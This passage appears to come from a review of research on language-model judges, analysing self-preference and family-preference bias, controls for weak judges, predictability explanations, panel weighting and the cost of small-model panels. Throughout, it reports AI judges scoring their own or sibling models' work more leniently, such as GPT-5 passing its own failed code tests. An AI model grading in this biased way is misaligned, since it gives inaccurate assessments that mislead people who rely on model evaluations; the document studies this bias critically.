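| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 | 53.9% | +2.8 |
| 7B | 37.6% | +4.9 | 52.8% | +10.3 |
| 14B | 24.9% | +9.2 | 60.0% | +12.9 |
| 32B | 22.3% | +11.9 | 67.6% | +17.1 |
| 72B | – | – | 62.0% | +19.3 |

On AlpacaEval, the two smallest models chose their own bad answers about half the time, and other models' bad answers just as often. A judge that guessed would do the same, so guessing probably explains most of the overrating that Chen, Wang and colleagues found in small models. The larger models made fewer mistakes on AlpacaEval, but authorship accounted for a larger share of them. The gap between how often models chose their own bad answers and how often they chose other models' grows with model size on both tests. Llama models show the same trend on MMLU, where the gap rises from 0.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B to 23.3 for Llama-3.3-70B.

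Some of these estimates are based on very few cases because large models seldom give wrong answers to easy questions. On MATH-500, only the 32B and 72B Qwen models kept a significant excess, and those results are based on just 24 and 20 wrong answers respectively.

The control also depends on how well the substitutes match. The judge's answer and its substitute both lost to the same opponent, but one may have lost narrowly and the other badly. If the substitutes tend to be better, the control overcorrects. Roytburg and colleagues restricted the substitutes first to those that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and then to those from models of similar overall accuracy. Both versions gave consistent though less precise results. These checks are reassuring for questions with right answers, but less so for open-ended ones, where other language models decided which answer was worse. If the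 judge also favours other models from its own family, a substitute from that family could hide some of the bias.

Weak judges and self-preferring judges call for different fixes when assembling a panel. A judge that guesses on hard questions helps every weak candidate, so barring it from grading its own answers would solve little, and the organiser needs a more accurate judge. The organiser has more reason to worry about who wrote the answer when the judge is large and accurate.

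The same distinction helps explain conflicting results on reasoning. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that harmful self-preference fell when judges reasoned step by step before voting, and fell further in models trained to reason at length. Once Roytburg and colleagues added their control, the benefit became inconsistent, and Qwen models tended to show more self-preference after reasoning. Reasoning probably helps a judge avoid bad votes of every kind, which would lower the uncontrolled measure even if the judge favoured its own answers as much as before.

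### Does self-preference grow with capability?

Another way to remove the effect of quality is to compare only answers that are about equally good. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 AlpacaEval requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equal one, with the pair shown in both orders. The researchers counted a model as voting for itself only if it chose its own answer in both orders. As a baseline, they measured how often the model chose a designated answer in both orders when other models had written the two answers.

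Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. The table lists six of these 20 models. Its last column shows how often each model picked the better of two answers when the difference in quality was large.

| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Difference (points) | Picked the clearly better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 | 87% |
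| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 | 81% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 47.6% | 35.2% | +12.4 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 | 82% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 23.6% | 38.8% | −15.2 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 | 84% |

Yang, Hu and colleagues' data do not show that stronger models generally have a larger self-preference, although their introduction says they often do. The six judges above were about equally good at spotting a clearly better answer, yet they include the models with the strongest preferences for and against their own answers, so this skill doesn't guarantee neutrality. Across all 20 models, the published figures give a correlation of only about 0.17 between this skill and self-preference. The researchers' own comparison of self-preference with the quality of each model's answers also showed no clear relationship.

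A self-preference score near zero doesn't guarantee a usable judge, either. Llama-3.2-3B scored near zero because it hardly ever chose the same answer again when the two answers were swapped, regardless of the answer's source.

These results are compatible with the finding that strong models are often right to prefer their own answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues counted every vote a judge gave its own answers, and better models' answers deserve more of those votes. Yang, Hu and colleagues tried to exclude deserved votes, and the self-preference that remained varied widely between models of similar skill. This excess grew steadily with model size in Qwen2.5, but that pattern may be particular to a few model families of that generation.

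Yang, Hu and colleagues meant the baseline to remove general preferences, such as one for long answers, but it does not. They count each pair twice, with each answer in turn as the designated one, so the baseline comes to about half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders, whatever its preferences. A model that both prefers and writes long answers will therefore appear to favour itself, even if it would favour anyone else's long answer just as much. The quality scores are also noisy, since GPT-5's and Gemini's scores differed by more than 0.25 on about half of the answers.

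The researchers also tested a remedy on the four models with the strongest self-preference. Each judge chose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of the five choices became its verdict. Self-preference fell by 31.5 percent on average. Much of that drop came from LongCat, where self-preference fell by 69.9 percent.

### The Chatbot Arena analysis

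On 30 September 2026, the team that runs Chatbot Arena published *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (Arena, 2026), an analysis of 1,460 English comparisons from that year. Twelve models judged the comparisons, some of which included an answer written by one of the judges. Arena reports that judges chose their own answers 70 percent more often than human voters chose those same answers. For example, if voters chose a model's answers in 40 of 100 comparisons, a 70 percent increase would mean the model chose them in 68. Most of the judges also favoured sibling models.

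Comparing judges with voters accounts for some models writing more popular answers, but it doesn't separate a judge's preference for its own answers from preferences that all the judges share. If every judge likes tidy formatting more than voters do, a model that formats its answers tidily will seem to favour itself. A better baseline would be how often the other eleven judges chose that model's answers.

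A second result from the analysis matters more for panels. Han and Kim report that when all twelve judges chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from a coin toss.

Self-preference can explain very little of that disagreement. A comparison has only two answers, so at most two of the twelve judges can have written one of them, and at least ten judges who wrote neither made the same choice. If two judges did write the answers, one of them voted against its own. Some of the disagreement must again be noise in the single votes. Any that remains would have to come from tastes or mistakes the judges share, which an organiser could not remove by stopping judges from grading their own answers.

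### Recognition of one's own text

Judges usually do not see who wrote an answer, but they may favour their own because they recognise the text. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) proposes this explanation. In its experiments, GPT-4 and Llama 2 could tell their own summaries of news articles from those of people and other models more often than chance would allow. Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, changed how well models did this. The better a model became at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them, in a roughly linear relationship.

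This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed how well the models recognised their own summaries. It still leaves open whether recognition causes self-preference in ordinary judges. Training a model to identify its own summary in a pair might also make it more likely to pick that summary when asked which is better.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary comparisons with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, using GPT-5 to decide which summaries were worse. Without the control, both models chose their own worse summaries about half the time. They chose other models' worse summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often, which suggests that they judged their own bad work more harshly. The tests were small, with 59 to 173 summaries each, and GPT-5 comes from the same developer as both judges. Even so, the original self-preference disappeared after the correction on the task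 that had made it well known. The new tests did not include the fine-tuned models, so they do not contradict the link between trained recognition and preference.

A comment on the forum post about the paper suggests that a judge might favour its own answers without recognising them. To grade an answer, a judge in effect answers the question again and compares the results. A model that made a mistake the first time is likely to repeat it, and will then mark the mistake as correct. But a judge that repeats its mistake should accept the same mistake just as readily from another model. Since the results held in the check with identical wrong answers, repeated mistakes are unlikely to account for all of the excess in the larger models.

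If judges favour their own answers because they recognise the style, disguising that style should weaken the preference. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each comparison in the same style. When that style was meant to be attractive, the amount by which Llama-3.1-8B overrated itself fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and the amount for Llama-3.1-70B fell from 3.3 to 1.4. Recognition could explain the drop, but so could a smaller gap in quality, since having one model rewrite both answers may bring them closer. A weak model's fair share of wins would then rise toward half, so it would appear to overrate itself less even if it judged by guessing.

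Roytburg and colleagues also measured how uncertain judges were about their votes, and found about the same uncertainty whether the bad answer was the judge's own or another model's. They take this as a sign that self-recognition does not drive the votes. The argument is weak, because their measure ignores which answer the judge favours. A judge is equally uncertain when it gives its own bad answer an 80 percent chance of being better and when it gives another model's bad answer a 20 percent chance.

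More recent evidence suggests that models have a limited ability to recognise the character of the model that wrote a text. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, asked models trained to have different characters to judge the same stories. A judge's character changed its scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories written by models with their own character. Judges were no better at recognising the writer's character when the writer came from their own model family.

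### A liking for predictable text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges like text they find predictable. The usual measure of this is perplexity. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each token a probability given those before it. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

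perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ).

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a model finds a text. If the model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Wataoka and colleagues found that judges rated low-perplexity answers more highly than people did, whether or not the judge had written them. A judge would then favour its own answers merely because it writes words it considers probable.

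An experiment by Chen, Wang and colleagues fits this account. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same set of conversations, which presumably made each model's answers more predictable to the other. After this training, Llama overrated its own answers by 2.1 points, down from 10.5, and Qwen by 1.1, down from 2.1. The change in Qwen is too small to mean much.

Later results make it unlikely that predictability is the whole explanation. If it were, nearly all models would favour their own answers, since those should be more predictable to them than other models' answers. But in the test by Yang, Hu and colleagues, nine of 20 models disfavoured their own, so something else must outweigh any effect of predictability in those nine.

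The control for weak judges also limits how much predictability can explain. If judges favour their own bad answers over other models' because their own are more predictable, the difference should appear in the excess, which averaged only about a tenth of the original effect. But the control doesn't rule out a general preference for predictable text. A mistake that many models make may be predictable to the judge whoever wrote it, and would then attract votes in both the original comparison and the control. Roytburg and colleagues did not repeat the perplexity experiment, so it is still unknown how much of its result comes from weak judging. If predictability influences judges, they should also favour sibling models, whose answers are likely to resemble their own.

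## Do judges favour other models from their own family?

A leaderboard organiser can stop a judge from grading its own answers, but the judge may still grade answers from other models in its family. A Qwen judge, for example, might score several other Qwen models. It shows family preference if it favours those models' answers more than the quality of the answers warrants.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested this with four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family supplied a judge and a set of answers to 194 prompts from three public benchmarks. Every judge compared every pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges). No judge graded its own answers. The researchers also tried a fifth family, Falcon, but dropped it under rules they had set in advance,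 because its judge called a tie 88.5 percent of the time.

They averaged each judge's two verdicts on a pair. An answer scored 1 if the judge chose it both times, and 0.5 if it won in one order and lost in the other. A candidate's support from a judge is its average score over all its contests, so 0.5 means it won as often as it lost.

### Holding the candidate fixed

A simple measure of family preference is the gap between a judge's support for its own family and its average support for the others. By this measure, Qwen's judge is heavily biased. It gave Qwen 0.620 and the other three families an average of 0.460, a gap of 16 points. Yi's judge gave Yi 0.497 and the others 0.501, which shows no bias towards its own family.

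However, Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest, so a fair judge would also have given Qwen more support than Yi. The gap mostly reflected the quality of the answers. Across the four families, it had a correlation of 0.95 with the candidates' ability, which Awuni and colleagues estimated with the Bradley-Terry model.

They solve this by keeping the candidate the same and changing the judge. Yi's own judge gave Yi 0.497, while the other three judges gave it 0.421 on average. All four judges saw the same answers, so the weakness of those answers lowers both scores and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other, leaving a lift of 7.6 points from Yi's own judge.

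| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three | Lift (points) | Gap within its own judge's scores (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 8.4 | about 6 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 7.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 3.4 | about 6 |

Yi and Qwen turn out to have the same lift, although they stood at opposite ends of the first measure. (Llama's lift is 3.4 rather than 3.3 because of rounding.)

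Some algebra makes the problem with the first measure clear. Let b_c be the amount by which candidate c's average support from all four judges exceeds one half, and let γ_jc be the amount that judge j adds to that average. Judge j's support for candidate c is then

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc.

The four values of b add up to zero, so if family f has strength b_f, the other three average −b_f/3. The values of γ also add up to zero, for each judge and for each candidate. Subtracting gives

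gap within one judge's scores = (4/3)(b_f + γ_ff)

lift = (4/3)γ_ff.

Yi's average support from all four judges was 0.440, so its b is −0.060, which lowers the gap by 0.080. Its γ is 0.057, which raises the gap by 0.076. The two nearly cancel, and their net effect on the gap is −0.004.

The average lift across the four families is 6.7 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4. The simpler measure gives the same average, because the strengths cancel when all four families count equally. The correction therefore matters for deciding which judges are biased, but it doesn't change the overall size of the effect in this experiment.

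### Unreliable judges

Judges chose a different winner in 55.4 percent of cases when the order of the two answers changed. The rate was 78.8 percent for the Gemma judge, 53.4 percent for Yi, 47.3 percent for Llama and 42.1 percent for Qwen.

Indecision alone can't produce conflict rates above 50 percent. If a judge picks a given answer with probability p in either order, and its two verdicts are independent, they conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. If it instead picks whichever answer comes first with probability q, regardless of content, the verdicts conflict with probability q² + (1 − q)², which ranges from one half to one. Gemma's rate corresponds to a q of about 0.88.

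When a judge's choice between two answers changes with their order, each answer gets half a point. This keeps position bias from looking like family preference, but it also hides any family preference the judge has on that pair. When Awuni and colleagues counted only the pairs on which a judge made the same choice in both orders, the average lift rose to 21.1 points. They do not treat this as a corrected estimate, because Qwen's judge has many more of these pairs than Gemma's, and these pairs may differ from the rest.

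Unreliable judging can also create a lift where there is no preference. The estimator removes differences in candidate strength but assumes that all judges are equally good at telling strong candidates from weak ones. If Yi's judge had chosen at random, it would have given Yi 0.5, close to the 0.497 it did give. Yi's lift might therefore come from a judge that cannot reliably tell Yi's weak answers from stronger ones. Roytburg and colleagues found the same problem in studies of self-preference.

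Guessing explains the other three lifts less well. The unrelated judges gave Qwen and Llama more than 0.5, so a judge that guessed would have lowered their support. Gemma's judge gave Gemma 0.543, also more than guessing would give. But a judge that is unusually good at telling candidates apart would raise a strong candidate's support, and Qwen had both the strongest answers and the steadiest judge.

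A rough calculation suggests that such differences in skill account for a small part of the average. If no judge favoured its family, and each separated strong candidates from weak ones in proportion to the share of pairs on which it keeps its choice, the published figures would imply an average lift of about one point instead of 6.7. This assumes that a judge that keeps its choice more often is also better at telling strong candidates from weak ones, which may not be true of Yi's.

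The size of the effect also depends on which judges are on the panel. The average lift fell to 3.7 points without Qwen's judge, but was between 7.1 and 9.1 when any other judge was removed. The lift was positive in all 72 versions of the analysis, which varied the treatment of ties, the prompts and the size of the judges, but it ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than the figure of 6.7.

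### The check against human labels

Awuni and colleagues also asked whether better answers might explain the lift. Annotators compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. The two annotators whose work met the study's standards agreed on 266 pairs, and 248 of these had verdicts from all four judges.

On those pairs, the researchers estimated that a family tie between judge and candidate multiplies the odds of support by about 1.45 (a regression coefficient of 0.370). The coefficient rose slightly, to 0.382, when they added the human verdict to the regression.

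The human labels add little evidence against quality as an explanation, because the crossed design had already controlled for quality. Every judge graded every pair, so good and bad answers had exactly the same mix of related and unrelated judges. No measure of an answer's quality could therefore account for much of the effect of a family tie, and the same holds for the controls for estimated ability and length.

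The labels could also be used to test whether a related judge is wrong. If Yi's judge matched the annotators more often than the other judges did on pairs with a Yi answer, its extra support for Yi might be better judgment, while a lower match rate would strengthen the case for bias. Such a test would need many pairs because the annotators agreed only moderately with one another (kappa of 0.48).

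### Predictable text

An answer's predictability, unlike its quality, varies from judge to judge, so it could explain why one judge rates an answer higher than the others do. Awuni and colleagues measured predictability on the first 400 characters of each answer. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 when the judge and the writer came from the same family and −1.38 when they did not. These correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4, so text from a judge's own family was about twice as easy for it to predict.

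The researchers then added a variable to their regression for how much more predictable one answer was to the judge than the other. The coefficient for a family tie fell from 0.299 to 0.116, a drop of 61 percent, but stayed statistically significant. Adding a measure of how similar the judge's and candidate's styles were, based on the overall meaning and manner of their texts, did not lower the coefficient in this way.

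The drop fits the idea that judges favour text they find predictable, but it does not prove it. Siblings probably share training data, which could make their answers both easier for the judge to predict and closer to what the judge rates highly, even if predictability itself has no influence. Predictable text may also sometimes be better. The 61 percent figure is not a share of the effect, because adding a variable to this kind of regression can change the size of the coefficients for purely mathematical reasons. However, 400 characters may be too few to capture how familiar a long answer is, so a fuller measure might explain more. Settling the question would require an experiment that varies how predictable answers are to a judge while keeping their quality the same.

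### Judges that score answers one at a time

Other researchers have looked for family preference in judges that score answers individually. In the study by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts and scored one another's answers on up to six qualities, such as completeness and conciseness. Three trained annotators also rated the answers. The researchers then fitted a regression of roughly this form:

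judge's score = leniency + slope × human score + bonus for own answers + bonus for siblings' answers.

The leniency and slope vary by judge to allow for some being more generous than others, and the last term measures family preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the judges that favoured their own answers, also gave a bonus to other models from their own families.

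This design compares different candidates under one judge and relies on the human ratings to correct for quality. Gaps or errors in those ratings can therefore look like family bias. Suppose GPT models write polished answers, every judge rewards polish, and the annotators ignore it. GPT judges will then seem to favour their family, even if Claude and Llama judges give the same answers equally high scores. Random errors in the ratings have a similar effect, because they leave part of the real difference in quality uncorrected. The three annotators gave identical ratings 81 percent of the time, but most ratings were high, so many would have matched by chance. Their agreement beyond chance was only 0.28, where 1 is perfect. Some of the apparent bonus for strong families could therefore be quality that the annotators missed.

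Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem on two of their three tests by using criteria that a program can check. Their judges used rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria. On IFEval, a criterion might be that an answer contains no commas, and on LiveCodeBench, that code passes a particular test. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, people wrote the criteria, and the majority verdict of five judges from different families served as the reference.

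For each judge, the researchers measured how often it marked a criterion as met when the answer had failed it. They divided the rate for siblings' answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers. A ratio above 1 means the judge was more lenient with its siblings. The table gives the ratios for seven of the twelve judges.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.10 |
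| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.11 | 1.20 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.06 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1.50 | 8.95 | 1.10 |
| GPT-5 | 1.16 | 11.91 | 1.37 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.07 | 1.70 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.10 | 1.62 | 0.89 |

Most of the IFEval ratios are too uncertain to distinguish from 1. The two OpenAI models have by far the largest ratios, both on LiveCodeBench. GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because it wrongly passes only 1.9 percent of the tests that unrelated models' programs fail. But the OpenAI models were also the best of the twelve at programming, and better programmers' mistakes tend to be harder to spot, so even a fair judge would miss more of them.

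The researchers found that GPT-5, judging alone, was 20 times as likely to pass its own failed tests as those of unrelated models. A panel of five judges, one from each family, deciding by majority, was still 4.2 times as likely to do so. A majority takes three votes, so at least two judges unrelated to GPT-5 must have passed each of the failed tests that the panel passed. GPT-5's errors are evidently hard for other judges to catch too, and the same may be true of its sibling model's errors.

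### HealthBench with the candidate held fixed

Pombal and colleagues also published how far each of the twelve judges scored each of the twelve models above or below the HealthBench reference, after subtracting each judge's general leniency. These figures make it possible to hold the candidate fixed, as in the four-family experiment. For each model, one takes the average from its siblings and subtracts the average from unrelated judges. The reference score is the same for all judges, so it cancels out, and it doesn't matter whether the reference was right. Averaging over the models in each family gives these lifts, in points on a 100-point scale:

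| Family | Lift from sibling judges |
|---|---|
| Gemma | +3.4 |
| GPT | +1.7 |
| Claude | +0.4 |
| Qwen | −0.2 |
| Llama | −1.6 |

Only two of the five families show a lift of more than a point. Gemma's lift comes mainly from its smallest judge, a 4-billion-parameter model. It overrated Gemma 3 12B by 8.5 points and underrated Qwen3-30B by 2.1, although the two had almost identical reference scores. Without that judge, Gemma's lift falls to about 0.5. Llama judges were somewhat harsher on each other than unrelated judges were, which is consistent with their ratio below 1. The Claude judges also had ratios below 1, but their lift is slightly positive, so there is little sign of a preference in either direction.

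The lifts are much smaller than in the pairwise experiment, though the two scales are not equivalent. One likely reason is the form of judging. Pombal and colleagues had nine open-weight judges grade IFEval answers in several ways, and self-preference was clearly stronger when a judge had to choose between two answers than when it checked criteria or gave a score. A slight bias is enough to decide a close comparison, but it has less room to affect a check for something specific, such as commas. The experiments also used different generations of the model families, and Gemma 2's behaviour is weak evidence of how Gemma 3 behaves.

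Predictability did not fully account for self-preference in this study. Even among the answers they found most predictable, judges on LiveCodeBench were 1.48 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when the answer was their own as when it was another model's. The ratio was only 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval, so the evidence for an effect separate from predictability comes mainly from programming.

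### Images and stories

Family preference also appears in judges of image captions. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models write captions for 4,500 images and score all 54,000 captions. They put the judges' average scores on a common scale, then held the caption writer fixed and compared scores across judges.

Four of the models contain a Qwen language model, which gives 12 pairings with one as judge and another as caption writer. In nine, the judge scored the writer higher than the average judge did. Chance would produce about six. Only one of the 494 other possible groups of four models had more such pairings. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured two later LLaVA models, by 1.4 and 1.3 standard deviations, and both had inherited material from it, such as training data or the component that connects images to text.

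Standard deviations do not show how much a ranking would change. If judges hardly differ in their scores for a model, even a slight preference is large when measured in standard deviations. The groups also depend on how a family is defined, since models from different developers can contain the same language model.

Garg found that judges favoured their own model family only slightly on stories, where taste matters most. In Chatbot Arena comparisons, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the company's models low scores. An organiser therefore can't assume that every judge favours its own family, or correct all judges by the same amount.

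### One related judge on a panel

On a panel that averages three judges, a 6.7-point lift from one judge raises a candidate's support by 6.7 / 3, or about 2.2 points. If the two candidates would otherwise tie, the result becomes 52.2 to 47.8. The shift is 1.3 points with one related judge out of five, and 4.5 points with two out of three.

The size of the shift depends on which judge the related one replaces. The 6.7-point lift comes from comparing a candidate's own judge with three others, one of which is related to its opponent. If each judge adds the same amount, x, to its own family's support in every contest, replacing a neutral judge with the candidate's relative adds x, and replacing the opponent's relative adds 2x. The average over the three possible replacements is 4x/3, so a lift of 6.7 implies that x is about 5. On a panel of three, the candidate gains 1.7 points when its relative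 replaces a neutral judge and 3.4 when it replaces the opponent's relative.

Shifts of this size matter only between close competitors, which are common on leaderboards. Awuni and colleagues found a median gap of 1.09 points between adjacent models in the top ten on AlpacaEval 2 in May 2026. AlpacaEval points and support from this panel measure different things, but a shift of 2.2 is at least not negligible compared with such gaps.

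The researchers also measured how often a panel's composition changes which candidate wins. They used the panel of all four judges as the reference because it is balanced by family, with one judge from each candidate's family. When one judge on a panel shared a family with one of the candidates, 18.5 percent of the pairwise outcomes differed from the reference.

Family preference did not cause all of those changes. Judges disagree for many reasons, and removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2 and 13.4 percent of outcomes. The changes were not all mistakes either, because the balanced panel is a standard of balance, not accuracy. The judges matched the annotators on only 57.1 percent of the pairs on which the annotators agreed.

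A panel with Gemma as its only judge differed from the reference on 58.3 percent of outcomes, compared with 22.1 percent for Qwen alone. Gemma answers appear in three of the six pairs, so favouring its own family could change at most half the outcomes. Most of the disagreement probably comes from position bias, since a judge that picks the first answer 88 percent of the time provides little information about either candidate, whatever its family.

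Unequal weights can give a judge from the tested model's family far more influence than it would have under equal weights. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond to requests that could put children at risk. Three judges score each response from 1 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). Claude Opus 4.6 has 70 percent of the weight, GPT-5.4 has 25 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro has 5 percent. A response fails if the weighted score is 1.7 or more.

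If Opus gives a response a 2, the total is at least 0.7 × 2 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 1.7, so the response fails regardless of the other judges' scores. If Opus gives it a 1, it fails only if GPT-5.4 gives it at least a 4, or if GPT-5.4 gives it a 3 and Gemini gives it a 5. A one-point bias in Opus's score can therefore decide the verdict, while the same bias in Gemini's score moves the total by only 0.05.

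Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Opus had the lowest failure rates, at 2.3 and 7.0 percent. GPT-5.4 had the highest, at 58.0 percent, even though it was also a judge. The Claude models may simply have responded more safely. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues chose the judges' weights to match human labels, and on separate test items the panel agreed with parents about as well as parents agreed with each other. But a panel can agree well with people overall and still be too lenient with one model family. Checking for this requires comparing Opus's scores for the Claude responses with the other judges' scores for the same responses.

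## Can a panel of small models judge as well as one large model?

Panels became popular partly because they can be cheap. Verga and colleagues at the AI company Cohere proposed them in 2024. They reported that three small models together agreed with people better than GPT-4 did, then the usual judge, and cost seven to eight times less.

### The experiment with three small judges

The panel consisted of Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Five of the six datasets contained questions with short reference answers. Candidate models had to look up information once for Natural Questions, TriviaQA and one version of HotpotQA, and several times for Bamboogle and another version of HotpotQA. Each judge saw the question, the reference and a candidate's answer and marked the answer correct or incorrect. The panel's verdict was the majority vote. The sixth dataset was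 Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena. The judges compared each candidate's answer to these prompts with one from an older GPT-4, and the panel averaged their scores.

The table gives kappas with human annotators for the five question-answering sets, and the tau with the Chatbot Arena leaderboard for Arena-Hard.

| Test | GPT-4 | Average panel member | Best panel member | Panel |
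|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.749 (Haiku) | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.885 | 0.902 (Command R) | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA, one search | 0.830 | 0.840 | 0.873 (Haiku) | 0.867 |
| HotpotQA, several searches | – | 0.854 | 0.886 (Command R) | 0.871 |
| Bamboogle | – | 0.876 | 0.898 (Haiku) | 0.896 |
| Arena-Hard (tau) | 0.667 | 0.709 | 0.730 (GPT-3.5) | 0.778 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all four tests for which Verga and colleagues published a GPT-4 figure. The margin on Arena-Hard is less impressive than it looks because the test had only nine candidates. Of the 36 possible pairs, the panel reversed the leaderboard's order for four and GPT-4 reversed it for six.

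Verga and colleagues also tested whether judges overrated some candidates more than others, which can change the ranking in a way that overrating every candidate by five points would not. On the two tests with several searches, they compared the accuracy each judge gave each candidate with the accuracy the annotators gave it. The standard deviation of the differences was lowest for the panel, at 2.2 points, and highest for GPT-3.5, at 6.1. On Bamboogle, each judge that was also a candidate overrated itself more than any other judge overrated it, but on a panel such a judge has only one of the three votes.

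The panel cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. For 10,000 judgments with 1,000 input and 100 output tokens each, that comes to about $17 for the panel and $130 for GPT-4 Turbo.

### How much the prompt mattered

On Natural Questions, GPT-4 had a kappa of 0.627, lower than the 0.651 of a simple program that checks whether the reference appears word for word in the answer. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was drawing on its own knowledge instead of just comparing the answer with the reference. They told it not to overthink the task or worry about whether the reference was true, and made some small formatting changes. Its kappa rose to 0.725, which closed about 70 percent of the gap with the panel.

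The new prompt raised Haiku's kappa slightly, to 0.757, but lowered Command R's to 0.687 and GPT-3.5's to 0.509. The panel's kappa fell to 0.699, so GPT-4 beat the panel with this prompt, and Haiku alone beat both. If the panel and GPT-4 each use the prompt that works better for them, the panel leads by 0.038 instead of 0.136.

The original prompt probably favoured the panel a little, because Verga and colleagues had chosen its number of examples to give the best average agreement across all the judges, most of which were on the panel.

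### What the experiment left open

Much of the panel's advantage came from its individual members rather than from pooling their verdicts. On Natural Questions, TriviaQA and Arena-Hard, each of the three small judges individually beat GPT-4. Replacing GPT-4 with an average panel member raised the kappa on Natural Questions by 0.109, and pooling the three members added another 0.027. These small models were evidently good at comparing a short reference with an answer. Verga and colleagues left harder material, such as mathematics and reasoning, to later work.

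They also tried few panel compositions, and none consisted only of large judges. A panel of GPT-4 and two models of similar size might have beaten the panel of small models, because pooling could have helped large judges just as much.

Cohere also had an interest in the results. Its Command R and Command R+ were among the candidates, Command R was on the panel, and its own annotators supplied the question-answering labels. The annotators saw one anonymous answer at a time and decided only whether it contained the reference answer, which left little room for favouritism. The Chatbot Arena rankings came from outside the company.

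### Three comparisons

The single judge that a panel is reported to beat may be the panel's average member, its best member or a large model outside the panel. In the 2024 experiment, the panel beat its average member on all six tests, its best member on three, and GPT-4 on all four tests where the two were compared.

The average member is the right comparison for a tester who has no way of telling the judges apart, since picking one at random will give an average result. A panel that averages scores is certain to match or beat this standard if the measure is squared error. If the correct score is t, judge i gives sᵢ, and the panel's mean is s̄, then

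(s̄ − t)² = average of (sᵢ − t)² − average of (sᵢ − s̄)².

The last term measures how far the judges differ from one another, and it can't be negative. For example, if the correct score is 7 and three judges give 6, 7 and 10, their average squared error is 3.33. The last term is 2.89, so the panel's squared error is 0.44.

A majority vote can be more or less accurate than the individual judges. If three judges are each right on 80 percent of items, the majority's accuracy can range from 70 percent, if every mistake is shared by exactly two judges, to 100 percent, if no two judges are wrong on the same item.

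Comparing a panel with its best member sets a harder standard, but a tester needs labels to know which member is best. Suppose one judge is right on 84 percent of items and another on 80 percent, and exactly one of them is right on a fifth of the items. The tester would need about 500 labelled items for the four-point gap to be twice its standard error. Many people use model judges because they can't afford such labels. Results from another task may not show which member is best either, because each of Verga and colleagues' three judges was the best on at least one test.

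Comparing a panel of small models with a large outside model matters mainly to someone who wants to save money. But if the panel matches the large model, one of the panel's members may match it too, for a third of the panel's price.

### Panels against their best member

Recent studies mostly find that a panel does about as well as its best member, or somewhat worse. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 judges with up to 14 billion parameters on whether answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions were correct. The best single judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, was right on 89.55 percent of 64,824 items. The best of the ten possible three-judge panels drawn from the top five judges was right on 89.61 percent. That gain is smaller than the margin of error, and the panel needed three times as many judgments.

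All five of those judges came from the Phi-4 and Qwen3 families, so more varied panels might have gained more. Laddha and colleagues conclude that reliable evaluation does not require large proprietary models, but they didn't test any such models. They also found that Phi-4, the best judge of correctness, came ninth on MT-Bench, where they measured judges against the scores of two much larger models.

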